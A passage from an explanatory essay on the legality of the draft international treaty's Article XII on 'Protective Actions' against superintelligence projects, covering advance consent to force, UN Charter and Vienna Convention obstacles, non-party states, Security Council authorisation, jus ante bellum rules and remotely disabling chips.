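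Any party could decide to act without a vote first. It would have to publish, as soon as security allowed, its reasons and its conditions for stopping. The Executive Council would then review whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed, and could respond to a violation with extra monitoring or a call for sanctions. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The version of Article XII on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It also requires a report to all the parties, which would at least make a biased review more embarrassing.

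### Can a state agree in advance to an attack on itself?

A state can consent to foreign force on its territory, and governments regularly invite foreign troops to help them. It is much more doubtful that a state can consent years in advance to an attack its government will probably oppose when it comes. There are some precedents. The African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state in grave circumstances such as genocide, but only after its assembly of leaders decides to do so. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each "take action" to restore the arrangements the treaty had established. Turkey relied on that clause when it invaded in 1974, and Cyprus denied that "action" included force. Article XII explicitly mentions military action, so it would at least avoid that argument.

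Article XII faces two legal obstacles. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter override those in other treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a *peremptory norm*, a rule so basic that states can't agree to set it aside. Lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as one. Defenders of Article XII could reply that there is no conflict, because force used with a state's consent doesn't violate the ban.

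That reply depends on the consent still being valid at the time of the attack. In 2005 the International Court of Justice found that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had been free to withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops at any time, without formalities. Consent in a treaty may be harder to withdraw, and the draft requires a year's notice from any party that wants to leave. Even so, a government under attack would say that it no longer consented, and few courts would be eager to rule that it could not withdraw. The draft's parties also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a reason to use force themselves. In effect, they give up part of a right to self-defence that the Charter calls "inherent".

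The parties could reduce these doubts by agreeing in advance to measures milder than bombing. A state can let inspectors seize chips or cut a building's power without any of the difficulties of consenting to an air strike.

### States that never signed

Article XII names non-parties, but under the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted them. To get round this limit, the article's opening paragraph states that self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. That statement would be evidence of how the parties read the Charter, but they can't change a non-party's rights by agreeing among themselves.

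The evidence could become important if enough states joined. The last-window test has at most four declared supporters, whereas a treaty with 150 members would show broad support for acting early against one particular danger. Over time, that support might help create a new rule of customary law. A state that had objected from the start could still argue that the rule didn't bind it, and the states most likely to object would be those that stayed out of the treaty to build superintelligence.

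Former members are a harder case. Under Article XV, a state that leaves remains subject to Protective Actions, so it at least agreed to this while it was a party. The drafters cite as a precedent the sanctions on North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and its authority did not depend on North Korea's membership of that treaty.

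The Council could do the same for AI. It would first have to decide that a project, or unauthorised development in general, was a threat to peace. It could then order sanctions or authorise force, and its orders would bind every UN member, including those that had not signed the treaty. The Council has made general rules before, as in 2004, when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. A similar resolution could make the compute limits and inspections compulsory everywhere, with a separate vote before anyone used force.

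A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. If the United States and China had already agreed on limits, neither would be likely to use its veto to protect a secret project in a third country, although Russia, Britain or France still could. But the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, would each almost certainly veto force against itself, so the legal route is most useful against smaller countries. Article XII also mentions an appeal to the Council as only one of several possible steps, including visa bans. To remove the legal doubt about non-parties, the drafters would have to make the Council's authorisation a condition of using force.

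### Law for the years before a war

Some lawyers would regulate weapons much earlier, without changing the rules on the use of force. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that international law deals with the start and conduct of war but largely neglects preparation for it, which Lubin divides into weapons development, the positioning of forces, intelligence and training. Designers of military AI make choices that may later lead soldiers to break the laws of war, and by then it is difficult to say who was responsible. Lubin suggests a special treaty for some technologies, but thinks it may more often be useful to interpret existing rules to cover preparation.

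*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) also calls for urgent international efforts to regulate AI, in response to warnings from the industry's leaders.

Such rules would give other states a legal complaint from the first day of a dangerous project, without having to show that an attack was imminent. They would not permit force, because breaking a rule on preparation is not an armed attack. Lubin discusses military technology, so the rules might not cover a commercial developer with no military customer. But if a state can lawfully demand information, impose sanctions or bring a case at month 0, it can act during the early months, when force would be preventive.

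The parties could also agree on a way to stop a project without force. The draft would allow the Executive Council to disable chips remotely when it can't verify what they are doing. Its notes also mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's declared clusters. If the switches worked within a day and inspectors reported dangerous internal use at month 4.25, there would still be about a week to stop it, even in the fast case. Since both states would have agreed to the switches, neither would have to prove that an attack was imminent before using them.

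But each country would be giving its rival the power to shut down chips that its own businesses and hospitals depended on. The drafters rely on an estimate that secure controls of this kind would take two to five years to develop. Even then, a developer determined to break the agreement would use chips without these controls.
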